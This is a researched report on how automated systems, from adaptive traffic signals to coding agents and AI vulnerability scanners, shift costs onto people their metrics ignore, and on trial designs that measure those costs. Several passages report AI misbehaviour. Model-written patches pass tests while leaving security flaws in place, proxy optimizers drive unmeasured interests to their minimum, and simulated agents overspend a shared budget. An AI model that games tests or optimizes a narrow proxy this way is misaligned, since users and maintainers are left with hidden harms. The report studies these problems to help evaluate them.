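In 2013 FHWA expected detailed records from signal controllers to replace much of the manual counting on side streets. These records show when each light changed and when vehicles crossed each detector. Software turns them into reports called automated traffic signal performance measures.

The National Academies' *Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures* (2026) reports a survey sent in February 2025 to the transportation departments of all 50 US states and the District of Columbia. Of the 42 that replied, 35 used automated measures. Thirty-three of those used data from the signals themselves, and 16 used data from vehicles or phones, either instead or as well.

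| How departments use automated measures | Number |
|---|---|
| Use signal data to examine single junctions | 31 of 33 |
| Use signal data to examine whole roads | 14 of 33 |
| Use signal data to examine networks | 5 of 33 |
| Review signal data for retiming only as needed | 26 of 33 |
| Have completed a return-on-investment analysis | 4 of 33 |
| Regularly use reports of greens too short to clear the queue | 20 of 35 |
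| Regularly use reports of delay on each approach | 13 of 35 |
| Regularly use reports of pedestrian delay | 11 of 35 |
| Analyse several modes of transport together | 3 of 35 |

Many states can now detect a neglected side street without sending an observer. The reports of green lights too short to clear the queue would reveal the problem that researchers in Champaign found by filming Kirby Avenue. The data also cover nights and weekends, which the Virginia observers had to leave out.

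Departments mostly use signal data to maintain and adjust individual junctions. Of the 33 that have such data, 14 do no reporting beyond the single junction, so they have no routine measure of whether delay has risen or fallen along a road or across a district. Staff shortages are the main obstacle, cited by 27 of the 33. National Academies researchers also found that 11 of the 35 departments had nobody dedicated to this work.

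Data from vehicles and phones cover larger areas more easily. All 16 departments that have such data use them for whole roads, and eight use them for networks. But quiet side streets produce fewer records, so the data may be least reliable there, which is also where displaced costs are easiest to overlook.

The two surveys are not directly comparable because cities and counties provided most of the answers in 2010, while the later survey covered only state departments, 20 of which used adaptive control. The later survey also had no question about how departments evaluated their adaptive systems. The available evidence suggests that agencies collect far more data than they did in 2010 but seldom use the data to calculate the total effect of a change.

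### Vendor figures and independent results

Rhythm Engineering, which makes InSync, has published results for ten roads in eight American towns and cities. Fontaine and colleagues reprint these results but found no independent evaluation of the sites. The table compares the company's results with the test-drive results from the 13 roads in Virginia's InSync pilot.

| | Vendor's ten roads | Virginia's 13 roads |
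|---|---|---|
| Change in stops | −70% to −100% | −62% to +17% |
| Median change in stops | −89% | −34% |
| Change in travel time | −26% to −49% | −31% to +12% |
| Median change in travel time | −43% | −13% |

The ranges for stops don't overlap. Even the worst of the vendor's roads did better than the best road in Virginia.

The vendor's figures could still be right, because the sites may have differed. Virginia had retimed its signals three to five years before the pilot, while the vendor's list does not describe the old timings. A company also has a reason to publish its best cases, whereas Fontaine and colleagues reported on every road in the pilot, including the one where Virginia removed the system. How the figures combine trips could also matter, since the southbound morning results from Lee's Summit would look much like the vendor's if reported alone.

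The vendor's list gives speed, stops, delay, travel time, fuel and emissions, with no separate figures for side streets. For Topeka, Kansas, it shows speed up 96% and travel time down 49%. Both figures describe the same change, since a trip that takes 51% as long is 1.96 times as fast.

Some public agencies, like vendors, choose the most impressive number. The US Department of Transportation's *Application of Adaptive Signal Control Technology in Arizona* (2021) advertises savings of "up to" 51% in weekday travel time. That figure is the best result, which may come from one direction at one time of day. Some published evaluations are unfavourable. FHWA lists a 1999 University of Nebraska study in which an adaptive system called SPOT increased travel time, delay and stops on a road in Omaha.

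### Recent claims from Shanghai, Beijing and Google

Officials in China have announced results for a new generation of systems they call AI signal control. Xinhua's *疏通城市“经络”，“AI”这样缓解超大城市拥堵* (2026), a July report from the state news agency, covers more than 1,200 junctions in Shanghai. Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) gives results for 13 junctions in Beijing's Sidaokou area. Beijing News' *“AI交警”上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策* (2026), an August commentary, describes a separate system on Chaoyang Road.

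Google's Green Light uses driving data from Google Maps to suggest changes to existing signal timings, which city engineers can accept or reject. Unlike an adaptive system, it does not itself adjust signals to traffic from minute to minute. Google Research's *Green Light* reports that the tool is available in more than 100 cities.

| | Shanghai | Beijing, Sidaokou | Beijing, Chaoyang Road | Green Light, overall | Green Light, Boston |
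|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported result | Average speed +4.1% (junctions), +14.3% (road sections), +12% (areas) | Speed about +21%, congestion index about −19% | Stops per round trip cut from 18–19 to 7–8 | Potential for up to 30% fewer stops and 10% lower emissions | Average delay −13.5%, unnecessary stops −20% |
| Comparison | Earlier traffic, old timings not described | Earlier traffic, old timings not described | Earlier trips, old timings not described | Earlier timings, quality not described | Earlier timings, quality not described |
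| Area | Over 1,200 junctions, 15 road sections, 5 areas | 13 junctions | One road with 29 sets of signals | Early data from coordinated junctions | Newly retimed junctions, number not given |
| Period | Not given | Not given | Off-peak, dates not given | Not given | Second phase of pilot, dates not given |
| Side streets | No separate figure | No separate figure | Not reported | No separate figure | No separate figure |
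| Pedestrians | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Neighbouring roads | No separate figure | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Where the table has gaps, the costs are unknown. Delays on side streets may have risen, fallen or stayed the same. Shanghai's area-wide speed figures may well include some side streets, which would make them more informative than a test drive along one road.

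#### Shanghai and Beijing

Over a fixed distance, Shanghai's speed gains amount to travel time savings of about 4%, 13% and 11%, and Beijing's 21% gain amounts to a saving of about 17%. These savings are within the range that independent researchers found in Virginia, so their size alone is no reason to doubt them.

Xinhua gives more detail about a 1.7-square-kilometre area around Shanghai's Changhai Hospital, where the police coordinated 20 junctions. According to navigation data, average speed rose by 13.2% while traffic volume rose by 14.9%, so lighter traffic can't explain the gain. If both figures cover the same roads and hours, dividing volume by speed implies that the number of vehicles on those roads at any moment rose by only 1.5%. The extra traffic may have come from neighbouring roads, which would then be quieter, or from new trips.

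Drivers queueing on the road for a full hospital car park caused the congestion. New signal timings can't add parking spaces, and Xinhua doesn't report whether drivers now wait less to park.

The signals may not account for all of the increase in traffic speeds in Shanghai. The software can also recommend changes to road lanes, and police officers who used to adjust signals by hand now spend more time enforcing traffic rules, both of which could raise speeds.

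One of Shanghai's successes involves deliberately holding traffic back. Near Wanhangdu Road and Yuyuan Road, queues used to spill out of an upstream junction. The system now releases cars from upstream in batches so they don't all reach the next stretch together. This resembles perimeter control, but Xinhua doesn't report how long cars wait at the upstream signal.

Beijing's two results for Sidaokou, a 21% rise in speed and a 19% fall in the congestion index, may reflect the same change. A common type of congestion index divides actual travel time by travel time on an empty road. If Beijing uses this type, a 21% rise in speed would lower the index by about 17%, close to the reported fall. The system can lengthen a green by 1 to 15 seconds when a junction is congested, but Beijing Daily does not report where those seconds come from.

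On Chaoyang Road, the reduction in stops is about 60% for a driver who travels the whole road and back outside peak hours, when spare green time is easiest to find. Beijing News does not report how many trips the figure covers.

#### Green Light

Google Research describes its 30% and 10% figures as early indications of potential. A footnote explains that the carbon estimate uses averages from coordinated junctions and a US Department of Energy emissions model, with one type of vehicle representing all traffic. According to Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*, the reported results came from 70 junctions, most of which did not have adaptive signals.

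Boston has published the more useful evidence. The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* gives results from an evaluation with the traffic-data company INRIX. By May 2025, when Google (2025) announced the expansion, the city had adopted recommendations at 114 junctions. The average 20% fall in unnecessary stops is a better guide to what another junction might gain than the "up to 33%" near the top of the announcement. The city does not define an unnecessary stop or say whether the average delay covers every approach.

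Matheus Vervloet, a Google product manager, told Scientific American that a Green Light recommendation might take a few seconds off one red light and shift that delay to another side of the junction. Google may be able to check whether total delay falls, because drivers use its maps on side streets too. Researchers in one study listed by Google Research examined changes to signal plans at more than 9,900 junctions in ten cities and found that many of the changes increased delay. Google gives each city an impact report a few weeks after a change, which is too soon to detect most induced traffic.

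Google also chose its test junctions to avoid bus lanes, bicycle lanes, trams and busy pedestrian crossings. This probably kept unmeasured costs low at those junctions, but it makes the results a poor guide to a crowded city centre.

City engineers have rejected some of Green Light's recommendations. Seattle reversed one timing change because it brought no net benefit. In Manchester, England, engineers often ignored the advice because they had set signals to give buses priority or to discourage drivers from cutting through residential areas. Green Light would count the resulting stops as a problem, even though the engineers intended them.

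## Displaced costs in other deployed AI agents

Software that speeds up one part of a job can leave more work for whoever does the rest. Researchers have measured some of the gains and added burdens from navigation apps, coding agents, programs that search for software flaws, and AI tools for scientists.

### Navigation apps

A navigation app's local metric is its user's travel time. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Cabannes and colleagues, 2021) simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and estimated that Google Maps users saved 6.5% of their travel time on average, and that users for whom the app found a different route saved 12.5%.

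Rerouting traffic harms the people who live along the new route. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) lists noise, pollution, damage to roads not built for through traffic, and danger near schools. The drivers sometimes save very little time.

*POTs* (2018) models the point at which Google's Waze app starts sending drivers through two towns beside busy highways. Driving through Leonia, New Jersey, normally takes 4 minutes, so Waze sends drivers there once the highway takes longer, which happens when highway traffic slows to about 31 miles an hour. For Lieusaint, in France, the threshold is 7 minutes, or 16 miles an hour. A driver facing 4 minutes and 10 seconds on the highway would save only 10 seconds by going through Leonia. The town could keep such drivers out by slowing its own streets, but that would also lengthen residents' trips.

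Counting every driver's time does not necessarily protect residents. *Socially-Aware Evaluation Framework for Transportation* (2021) compares three simulations. In one, all drivers take their own quickest route, which is roughly what navigation apps recommend. In the other two, a planner assigns the routes.

| | Each driver's quickest route | Least total travel time | Least total fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
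| Residential streets' share of vehicle-miles | 4% | 5% | 11% |
| Delay on residential streets (hours) | 62 | 41 | 900 |

Minimizing total travel time put more traffic on residential streets but reduced delay there by a third. Those streets' share of total delay still rose, so total delay must have fallen by more than a third. Minimizing fuel use sent far more cars through residential areas and past schools.

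As more drivers follow navigation apps, their routes concentrate on fewer roads, according to simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024). Streets that the apps avoid may become quieter, so more traffic on one residential street does not mean residents as a group are worse off.

All these results come from models, and they do not compare drivers' time with residents' noise or danger on a common scale. Counting cars on real streets would help, but the counts would also include drivers who already knew the shortcut and any general growth in traffic.

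### Coding agents

A coding agent edits software, runs tests and submits changes with varying amounts of supervision. Its local metric is often how much code it produces or how many tests the code passes. Other people may have to review, correct and maintain that code.

*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) examines the 2021 preview of GitHub Copilot, an early tool that suggests code as a programmer types. Copilot officially supported only some programming languages, so the study compares Microsoft-owned open-source projects in those languages with projects in others. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compares 806 projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) applies a similar design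 to projects that began receiving changes written by agents.

| | Output | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Least active contributors made 43.5% more commits (saved sets of changes) | Core developers reviewed 6.5% more and made 19% fewer commits of their own; rework rose 2.4% |
| He and colleagues | Lines added rose to 3–5 times the usual number in the first month; the gain was gone after two months | Automated code warnings rose 30% and complexity 41% |
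| *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* | Large early gains, but only where agents were a project's first AI tool | Warnings rose about 18% and complexity 39% |

The Copilot result most resembles the trade-off between a main street and its side streets. Occasional contributors gained, core developers took on more reviewing, and total output still rose. Commit counts don't show whether the projects benefited overall, because a core developer's commit may be worth more than an occasional contributor's. The extra reviewing may explain only part of the 19% drop in core developers' own coding. It would explain the whole drop only if they had already been spending about three times as long on reviews as on their own code. Some may have moved to other projects.

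In the Cursor projects, the cost came later and fell on whoever was still working on the code, so an evaluation that ended after the first month would have recorded only the gain. He et al. come closest to comparing the gain with the cost, because they also estimated how warnings and complexity affected later output and found that both reduced it.

Warnings may have risen only because the projects added more code, although complexity rose even after the researchers accounted for the pace of development. Developers may also have adopted Cursor just as they began a burst of work, which would exaggerate the early gain. Half the projects had three or fewer contributors, and all had adopted Cursor by March 2025, so the results may not apply to large companies or to newer agents.

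Skipping review saves time at first but may add maintenance work later. Across 177 projects, *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) finds that each 10-point rise in the percentage of changes merged without review goes with about 6% more maintenance burden from agents' code. If this relationship held over a wide range, a project that skipped review for 70% of changes would have about a third more of this burden than one that skipped it for 20%. Projects that skip reviews may be careless in other ways, so the missing reviews may not be the cause.

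Agents can do some of the reviewing, but running them costs money too. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that, across 465 changes written by agents, agents reviewing lower-quality code took more steps and processed more text without making more comments. This extra work would add to the project owner's computing bills instead of developers' hours.

Passing tests can also hide a risk to users. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two AI models write patches for six serious and complex security flaws. Few patches blocked every known attack without changing how the software behaved. Some passed the tests but left the underlying flaw in place, so the developer would have recorded a success while users remained vulnerable. Six difficult flaws are too few to show how often this happens with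 ordinary patches.

### Software flaws found by AI

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model to search for security flaws. Anthropic also scans open-source software and reports the flaws it finds to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that by 2 November Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers. Anthropic (2026) gives a higher count of 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported, or about 12%. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report.

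Figures in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) imply that 63% of the ledger's entries had appeared since 8 September. But the number marked as fixed rose by only 15 in that time, so maintainers do not seem to have been working quickly through the older entries either.

The unfixed flaws were in the software before Anthropic found them, but checking the reports is new work, and some of the reports are wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 reports, 19 did not describe a vulnerability, six described minor ones and nine were still undecided. About one in four of the decided reports described a real flaw.

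Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked for Anthropic, a much higher rate than curl's. But they had checked only 17% of all findings, and the 94.2% includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Curl may also be unusual, because people have been searching its code for flaws for years.

Software users gain if maintainers fix a flaw before attackers find it. Neither Anthropic's nor VulnCheck's figures compare that benefit with the hours maintainers spend. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, reports that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. This could mean that most of the flaws were unimportant, or that maintainers fixed them in time.

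Companies that search their own code are also responsible for checking the results. One Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, according to Anthropic. For open-source software, Anthropic has paid outside firms to check findings. Even so, Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October 2026 people had reviewed only about 6,000 of the more than 29,000 possible flaws the company had found. By November, Anthropic had sent maintainers 3,225 findings without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them. This reduces Anthropic's backlog by moving the checking to maintainers.

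Verifying flaws before reporting them may lead to more fixes. Cornelißen runs a much smaller project that does this, and says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. The projects and the flaws differ from Anthropic's, so verification may not be the only reason for the higher fix rate.

### Backlogs in science

Scientists who use AI often do the extra checking themselves. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

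Codreanu told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46% of the scientists who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking AI output. A scientist who saved seven hours and spent a quarter of them checking would still have more than five left.

A delay in testing a hypothesis does little harm, unlike a delay at a red light. The backlog of untested hypotheses may have grown because AI helps scientists find more good ideas, because they have become more ambitious, or because laboratory budgets have not kept up. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the researchers did not assess the quality of the hypotheses. They recruited scientists through online panels, which may include too many frequent AI users. The scientists' answers also cannot show whether laboratories made more or fewer discoveries.

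### When a new bottleneck is harmless

A sceptic could reply that productivity normally grows this way. When one step becomes faster, work piles up at the next, and people then invest in speeding up that step. Codreanu and colleagues similarly expect AI's eventual effect on science to depend on investment in removing the new bottlenecks. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, likewise warn that speeding up some research tasks may do little for overall progress if other essential tasks stay slow. That would make the gain smaller than it first appears, but would not make anyone worse off.

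A hypothetical laboratory produces 10 hypotheses a week and can test 12. Half are correct, so it confirms five. AI then raises the supply to 20, so the laboratory tests 12 and adds eight to its backlog each week. If half are still correct, it confirms six a week, one more than before, even though its backlog is growing. If only 30% are correct, it confirms 3.6. The break-even point is 42%, assuming that the scientists choose what to test at random. If they can easily pick out the best ideas, the extra bad ones do little harm.

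Curl's maintainers have less choice, because they often cannot tell whether a report is right without investigating it. Each false report takes time they could have spent fixing a real flaw. It is also hard to call the Cursor results a harmless bottleneck, since the added complexity slowed later work. At least on present evidence, the sceptical view fits science better, and it fits companies that can hire more people to fix the flaws they find.

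### What happens when an objective leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that optimizing an incomplete objective can eventually do unlimited damage. In its model, a person values $L$ attributes of the world, and more of any attribute raises the person's utility $U(s)$. Each attribute has a minimum value $b_i$. Physical limits restrict the world to states where $C(s) \le 0$. Because $C$ also rises with every attribute, increasing one eventually requires decreasing another. A robot keeps improving a proxy objective that covers only $J < L$ of the attributes, as far as it can.

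If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective will be at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower one of them slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the objective includes.

The main theorem gives the conditions under which this does serious harm. For every utility level, the possible states that give at least that much utility must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any utility level $u$, however low, optimization eventually brings the person's utility down to $u$ or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if the set is not closed and bounded for some level, this guarantee fails for some proxies.

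A simplified example with invented scores shows why the minimum matters. Main-street service scores $m$ and side-street service scores $s$, where neither score can be negative and $m^2 + s^2 \le 100$. The city values $m + s$, but the controller maximizes only $m$.

| Main street | Side streets | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 7 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| 9 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10.0 |

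The first improvement to the main street helps the city, but later ones do more harm than good. A rule that kept the side streets at 6 or above would leave the city no worse off than at the start. Even without such a rule, the total cannot fall below 10. Damage can grow without limit only if some attribute can keep getting worse, the optimizer never stops, and nobody corrects the objective.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. The first is for the robot to hold constant every attribute that its proxy omits. Any gain on the proxy is then a real gain, but this is difficult when the list of attributes is long or unknown. The second is for people to update the proxy regularly, so that it always covers the attributes where the same resources would currently add the most utility. In the example, the proxy would cover the main street until both scores reach about 7.1, when the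 controller should stop. This second remedy works only if the robot does not waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

Rewarding an intermediate step can also keep an agent from reaching its goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that must pass through a useful intermediate state to reach a valuable goal. If the proxy reward for being in the intermediate state is even a twentieth of the reward for the goal, the agent may stay there indefinitely, because reaching the goal sends it back to a long period with little reward. Rewarding a program for the number of flaws it reports could have a similar effect if the aim is to get them fixed.

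### How signals differ from general agents

Traffic signals are a mild case because engineers can set a minimum green time for each movement, which limits how far the controller can favor the main road over a side street. Seven seconds of green in every 90-second cycle lets about 140 cars an hour through in each lane. If more arrive, the queue can grow without limit, so a minimum green is weaker protection than a maximum wait.

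A signal controller also has few possible actions. It can change the timings, but it cannot build a road or rewrite the test engineers use to judge it. Side-street queues usually form close to the signal that causes them, where drivers notice and complain. Engineers can then return to a timed plan, as they did in Champaign.

A coding agent can take many more kinds of action than a traffic signal, including writing a patch that passes a test without fixing the flaw. The resulting problem may appear months later in another part of the program, where nobody connects it with the original change. Maintainers' time has no protection equivalent to a signal's minimum green time. Agents can also produce work faster than people can check it, which leaves people too little time to react.

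In other respects, general agents may cause fewer problems than signals. A coding agent can fix a bug without making anyone else worse off, whereas a signal that gives green to one movement must stop the movements that conflict with it. Agents can also help with the checking their work requires, and developers can instruct them in plain language to keep changes small and easy to maintain.

People who receive an agent's work can sometimes refuse it or set conditions for accepting it, unlike a driver stuck on a side street. Since 26 October 2026, the curl project has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts, because it was receiving so many reports. This may save its maintainers time, but attackers can now read about those flaws before anyone has fixed them.

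## How to test a deployed agent for displaced costs

A test can find a displaced cost only if it measures the effects on the people who bear that cost, so the evaluator should begin by listing everyone the system could affect. For traffic signals, the list includes drivers on side streets and parallel roads, drivers queueing before the first signal (as in Jacksonville) or beyond the last, pedestrians, and bus passengers.

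The list is harder to write for software agents. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, give the examples of a colleague whose work changes when an agent edits shared code, and a passenger whose trip a booking agent cancels. Of the 63 public papers, manuals and policy documents about agents they examined, 40 clearly explained how agents use tools, but only two clearly explained how to recover from a wrong action, and only one described a way for people to challenge it. They chose documents with plenty of technical detail, so ordinary product pages probably explain even less. The list should also include those who cannot complain, such as animals. *HarvestBench* (2026) measures what an agent will give up to avoid killing animals whose interests conflict with its task.

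The evaluator should then set the evaluation boundary in writing, before seeing any results. This makes it harder to report only the best road at the best time of day, as in the headline figure for Lee's Summit. If a group is too expensive to measure, the plan should list it as unmeasured instead of assuming no change. The old system also needs tuning before the trial, so that the measured gain from the new system doesn't include the benefit of repairs the old one needed anyway.

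The evaluator needs a measure for each group that keeps worsening as the group's situation worsens. For side streets, FHWA suggests the share of green time during which vehicles occupy the detector. That share cannot exceed 100%, so it can be the same whether a green is barely long enough or leaves 50 cars waiting. Queue length would show the difference. Similarly, the number of changes a software reviewer approves each week does not show how many are waiting, so the evaluator should also count the backlog and the reviewer's hours.

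### Why an A/B test can count a transfer as a gain

Companies usually test a new product with an A/B test, in which they give it to a random half of users and compare the two halves. This doesn't work if the product also affects people who don't have it, which statisticians call interference.

Suppose a clinic has 100 free appointments a week and 200 people who want one. Normally half of them get one. A company then gives 100 of these people, chosen at random, a booking agent that checks the clinic's website every few seconds.

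| | Nobody has the agent | Half have it | Everybody has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the agent who get an appointment | – | 60 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| People without it who get an appointment | 100 of 200 | 40 of 100 | – |

The A/B test compares 60% with 40% and measures a gain of 20 percentage points, but the users gained only 10. The others lost 10, and the clinic saw the same number of patients. If everybody had the agent, they would be no better off than before.

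If $Y_0$ is the success rate when nobody has the agent, and $Y_T$ and $Y_C$ are the rates in the treated and control groups, the test measures

$$Y_T - Y_C = (Y_T - Y_0) - (Y_C - Y_0)$$

The last bracket is negative when the control group loses, so subtracting it adds the harm to the measured benefit. A larger sample would measure the 20 points more precisely but would not remove this bias. Interference can also hide a benefit. If a customer-service agent frees human staff to answer other customers sooner, the control group gains too, and the test understates the improvement.

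### Alternating trials

One solution is to give everybody the same system at any one time and switch between systems at random times. Technology companies call this kind of randomized on/off trial a switchback experiment. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company with a new pricing rule. Using the rule for only some drivers would change how the others behave, so the company alternates between rules for the whole city.

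The main difficulty is carry-over, the effect of one period's system on later periods. Suppose carry-over lasts $m$ periods in a trial of $T$ periods. The evaluator wants to know the average difference between leaving the system on and leaving it off:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}\left[Y_t(\text{on}) - Y_t(\text{off})\right]$$

Here "on" and "off" mean that the system has been in that state for the current period and the $m$ periods before it. The estimate uses only periods that meet this condition, and weights each outcome by one over the probability that the random schedule would produce such a run. For instance, a run that spans two coin tosses has a one-in-four chance of being all "on", so its outcome gets a weight of four.

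The evaluator has to switch rarely enough to get many uninterrupted runs but often enough to get many independent comparisons. Bojinov and colleagues looked for the schedule with the smallest error in the worst case, assuming only that outcomes stay within some limit. They proved that the evaluator should toss a fair coin every $m$ periods, where $m$ is the number of periods the carry-over lasts, except that the first and last blocks should last $2m$ periods. In a 12-hour trial with two hours of carry-over, the tosses come at the start of hours 1, 5, 7 and 9.

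Underestimating how long carry-over lasts is worse than overestimating it. In one of the researchers' simulations, the true effect was 3 and carry-over lasted two periods. When they assumed one period, the average estimate was only 2. When they assumed three, the average estimate was correct, but the variance of the estimates was 50% higher. The data can help determine the right length, but each test needs a trial more than 100 times as long as the carry-over. That is about eight days if carry-over lasts two hours, and nearly eight years if it lasts four weeks.

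In practice, carry-over may fade gradually without ever fully ending. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) analyses this case and recommends discarding the data from a "burn-in" period after each switch. With the standard design, the error shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt[3]{T}$, where $T$ is the length of the trial, so halving the error takes a trial at least eight times as long. With burn-in periods, the error shrinks as $\sqrt{\log(T)/T}$, so a trial a little over four times as long is enough to halve it.

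*Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) notes that other experiments running at the same time can bias a test's result. A city testing its signals should therefore not try out new bus lanes on the same roads in the same weeks.

Traffic queues usually clear overnight, so a city that randomizes its schedule, as Mesa did, could toss a coin each night to choose the next day's signal system. Blocks of a month or more would also capture some of the effect of drivers learning new routes, but a year-long trial would then have only about a dozen blocks.

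### Randomizing whole areas

An evaluator can give people months to adjust by randomizing over places instead of times. Randomly chosen districts get the new system and keep it, while the others keep the old one. The evaluator should draw the district boundaries so that most interference stays within each district.

This design is less precise, because junctions in the same district tend to have good and bad days together. If each district has $k$ junctions and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the variance of the estimate is

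$$1 + (k-1)\rho$$

times what it would be with the same number of independent junctions. With 20 districts of 10 junctions and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the 200 junctions provide about as much information as 54 independent ones.

Traffic still crosses district borders, so evaluators often leave a buffer zone along the edge of each district. Suppose a district is a grid of 10 by 10 junctions and the new signals go into the central 6 by 6. The buffer around them is two junctions deep and keeps its old signals. It takes up 64 of the 100 junctions, but it makes traffic from one centre less likely to affect the next.

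An evaluator looking for displaced costs should keep the data from the buffer, which evaluators discard in many trials. Traffic that leaves the centre has to pass through the buffer, and any queue it causes will probably form there. The evaluator should compare buffers around new signals with buffers around old ones and add the difference to the result for the centres. Random assignment determined which buffers surround new signals, so this comparison is as fair as the one between the centres.

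### Randomizing in two stages

Neither design directly measures how much people without a new service lose when others get it. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) measured this loss for a French programme in which private agencies helped young graduates find work. If those graduates only took jobs that other applicants would have got, the programme would look successful without reducing unemployment.

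The researchers first randomly assigned each of 235 local job markets a share of eligible job seekers who would get an offer of help: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They then chose individuals at random within each area to match that share. The areas with no offers show what happens without the programme. The table gives percentage-point differences in the chance of having a long-term job after eight months, for people who were not employed at the start.

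| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| People with an offer, compared with people without one in areas that had the programme | +2.5 |
| People without an offer in those areas, compared with people in areas without the programme | −2.1 |
| People with an offer, compared with people in areas without the programme | +0.4 |

An ordinary experiment would have produced only the first row. The loss in the second row is significant at the 10% level but not at 5%, and the gain in the last row could easily be due to chance.

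Fewer than half of the unemployed people who received an offer took part, so the effect per participant was larger than the effect per offer. By the ordinary comparison, 57 of every 1,000 participants found a long-term job because of the programme, but the figure was 36 when they were compared with people in areas that had no programme. For every 1,000 participants, the same areas had about 2,300 eligible non-participants, an estimated 48 of whom missed out on a job because of the programme. The point estimate is therefore a net loss of 12 jobs per 1,000 participants, though the margin of error includes zero and some net gain.

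Displacement was greatest where jobs were scarce. In areas with high unemployment during the 2008 recession, non-participants' chances of a long-term job fell by 7.7 percentage points.

In their experiment, Crépon and colleagues could not measure losses among older or less educated job seekers who competed for the same jobs. They also could not show that displacement grew as more people got offers, probably because eligible people made up only 19% of young job seekers and many of them turned the offer down.

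### Which design suits which system

For signals on one road, a switchback trial is usually best, because engineers can change the timings overnight and there is no second identical road to compare it with. A city that plans to install adaptive signals in many districts could choose the first districts at random and leave buffers between them.

Switchbacks do not suit coding agents, because code stays in a project after the agent is switched off. Carry-over can therefore last for months, as it did in the projects that adopted Cursor. Randomizing whole teams or projects is better, with those that share reviewers grouped together. A large company could also randomize in two stages, first the share of developers in each division who get the agent, and then which developers those are. This would let it check whether developers without the agent wait longer for reviews in divisions where most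 of their colleagues have it.

For a customer-facing agent, the choice of test depends on what customers compete for. If they share a telephone queue that clears by evening, the company can alternate days with and without the agent. If they compete for appointments or a fixed refund budget, it can randomize in two stages across its branches.

Scoring each conversation separately is also not enough when agents share a budget. In *EAIR* (2026), a set of simulations of company agents, several customer-service agents shared a quarterly compensation budget of $40, and each could approve payments of up to $20 without asking. The agents overspent the budget in 48 of 60 simulated quarters. In 47 of these, they did so through individually permitted payments, so a reviewer who checked one payment at a time could have approved them all.

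### Adding up an invented account

Suppose a trial of adaptive signals produces the daily changes in delay below. All the figures are invented. Vehicles carry 1.3 people on average. The last column gives 95% margins of error.

| Group | Measured change | Change in person-hours | Margin of error (person-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main street | −40 vehicle-hours | −52.0 | ±7.8 |
| Side streets | +12 vehicle-hours | +15.6 | ±5.2 |
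| Neighbouring roads | +15 vehicle-hours | +19.5 | ±10.4 |
| Pedestrians | +8 person-hours | +8.0 | ±3.0 |
| Total | | −8.9 | ±14.3 |

Main-street drivers save 52 person-hours a day, but other people lose 43.1 person-hours, or 83% of that saving. The city's net gain is 8.9 person-hours a day.

If the errors are independent, the margin for the total is the square root of the sum of the squared margins, or 14.3. The true result could range from a gain of 23 person-hours to a loss of 5. A study of the main street alone would look conclusive, with a saving of 52 person-hours and a margin of 8.

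More than half of the variance in the estimated total comes from the neighbouring roads, so the evaluator should collect more data there first. Halving the margin of error for those roads would take about four times as much data and reduce the margin for the total to 11. Also halving the main-street margin would bring the total's margin just below 8.9, barely enough to conclude that the city gains.

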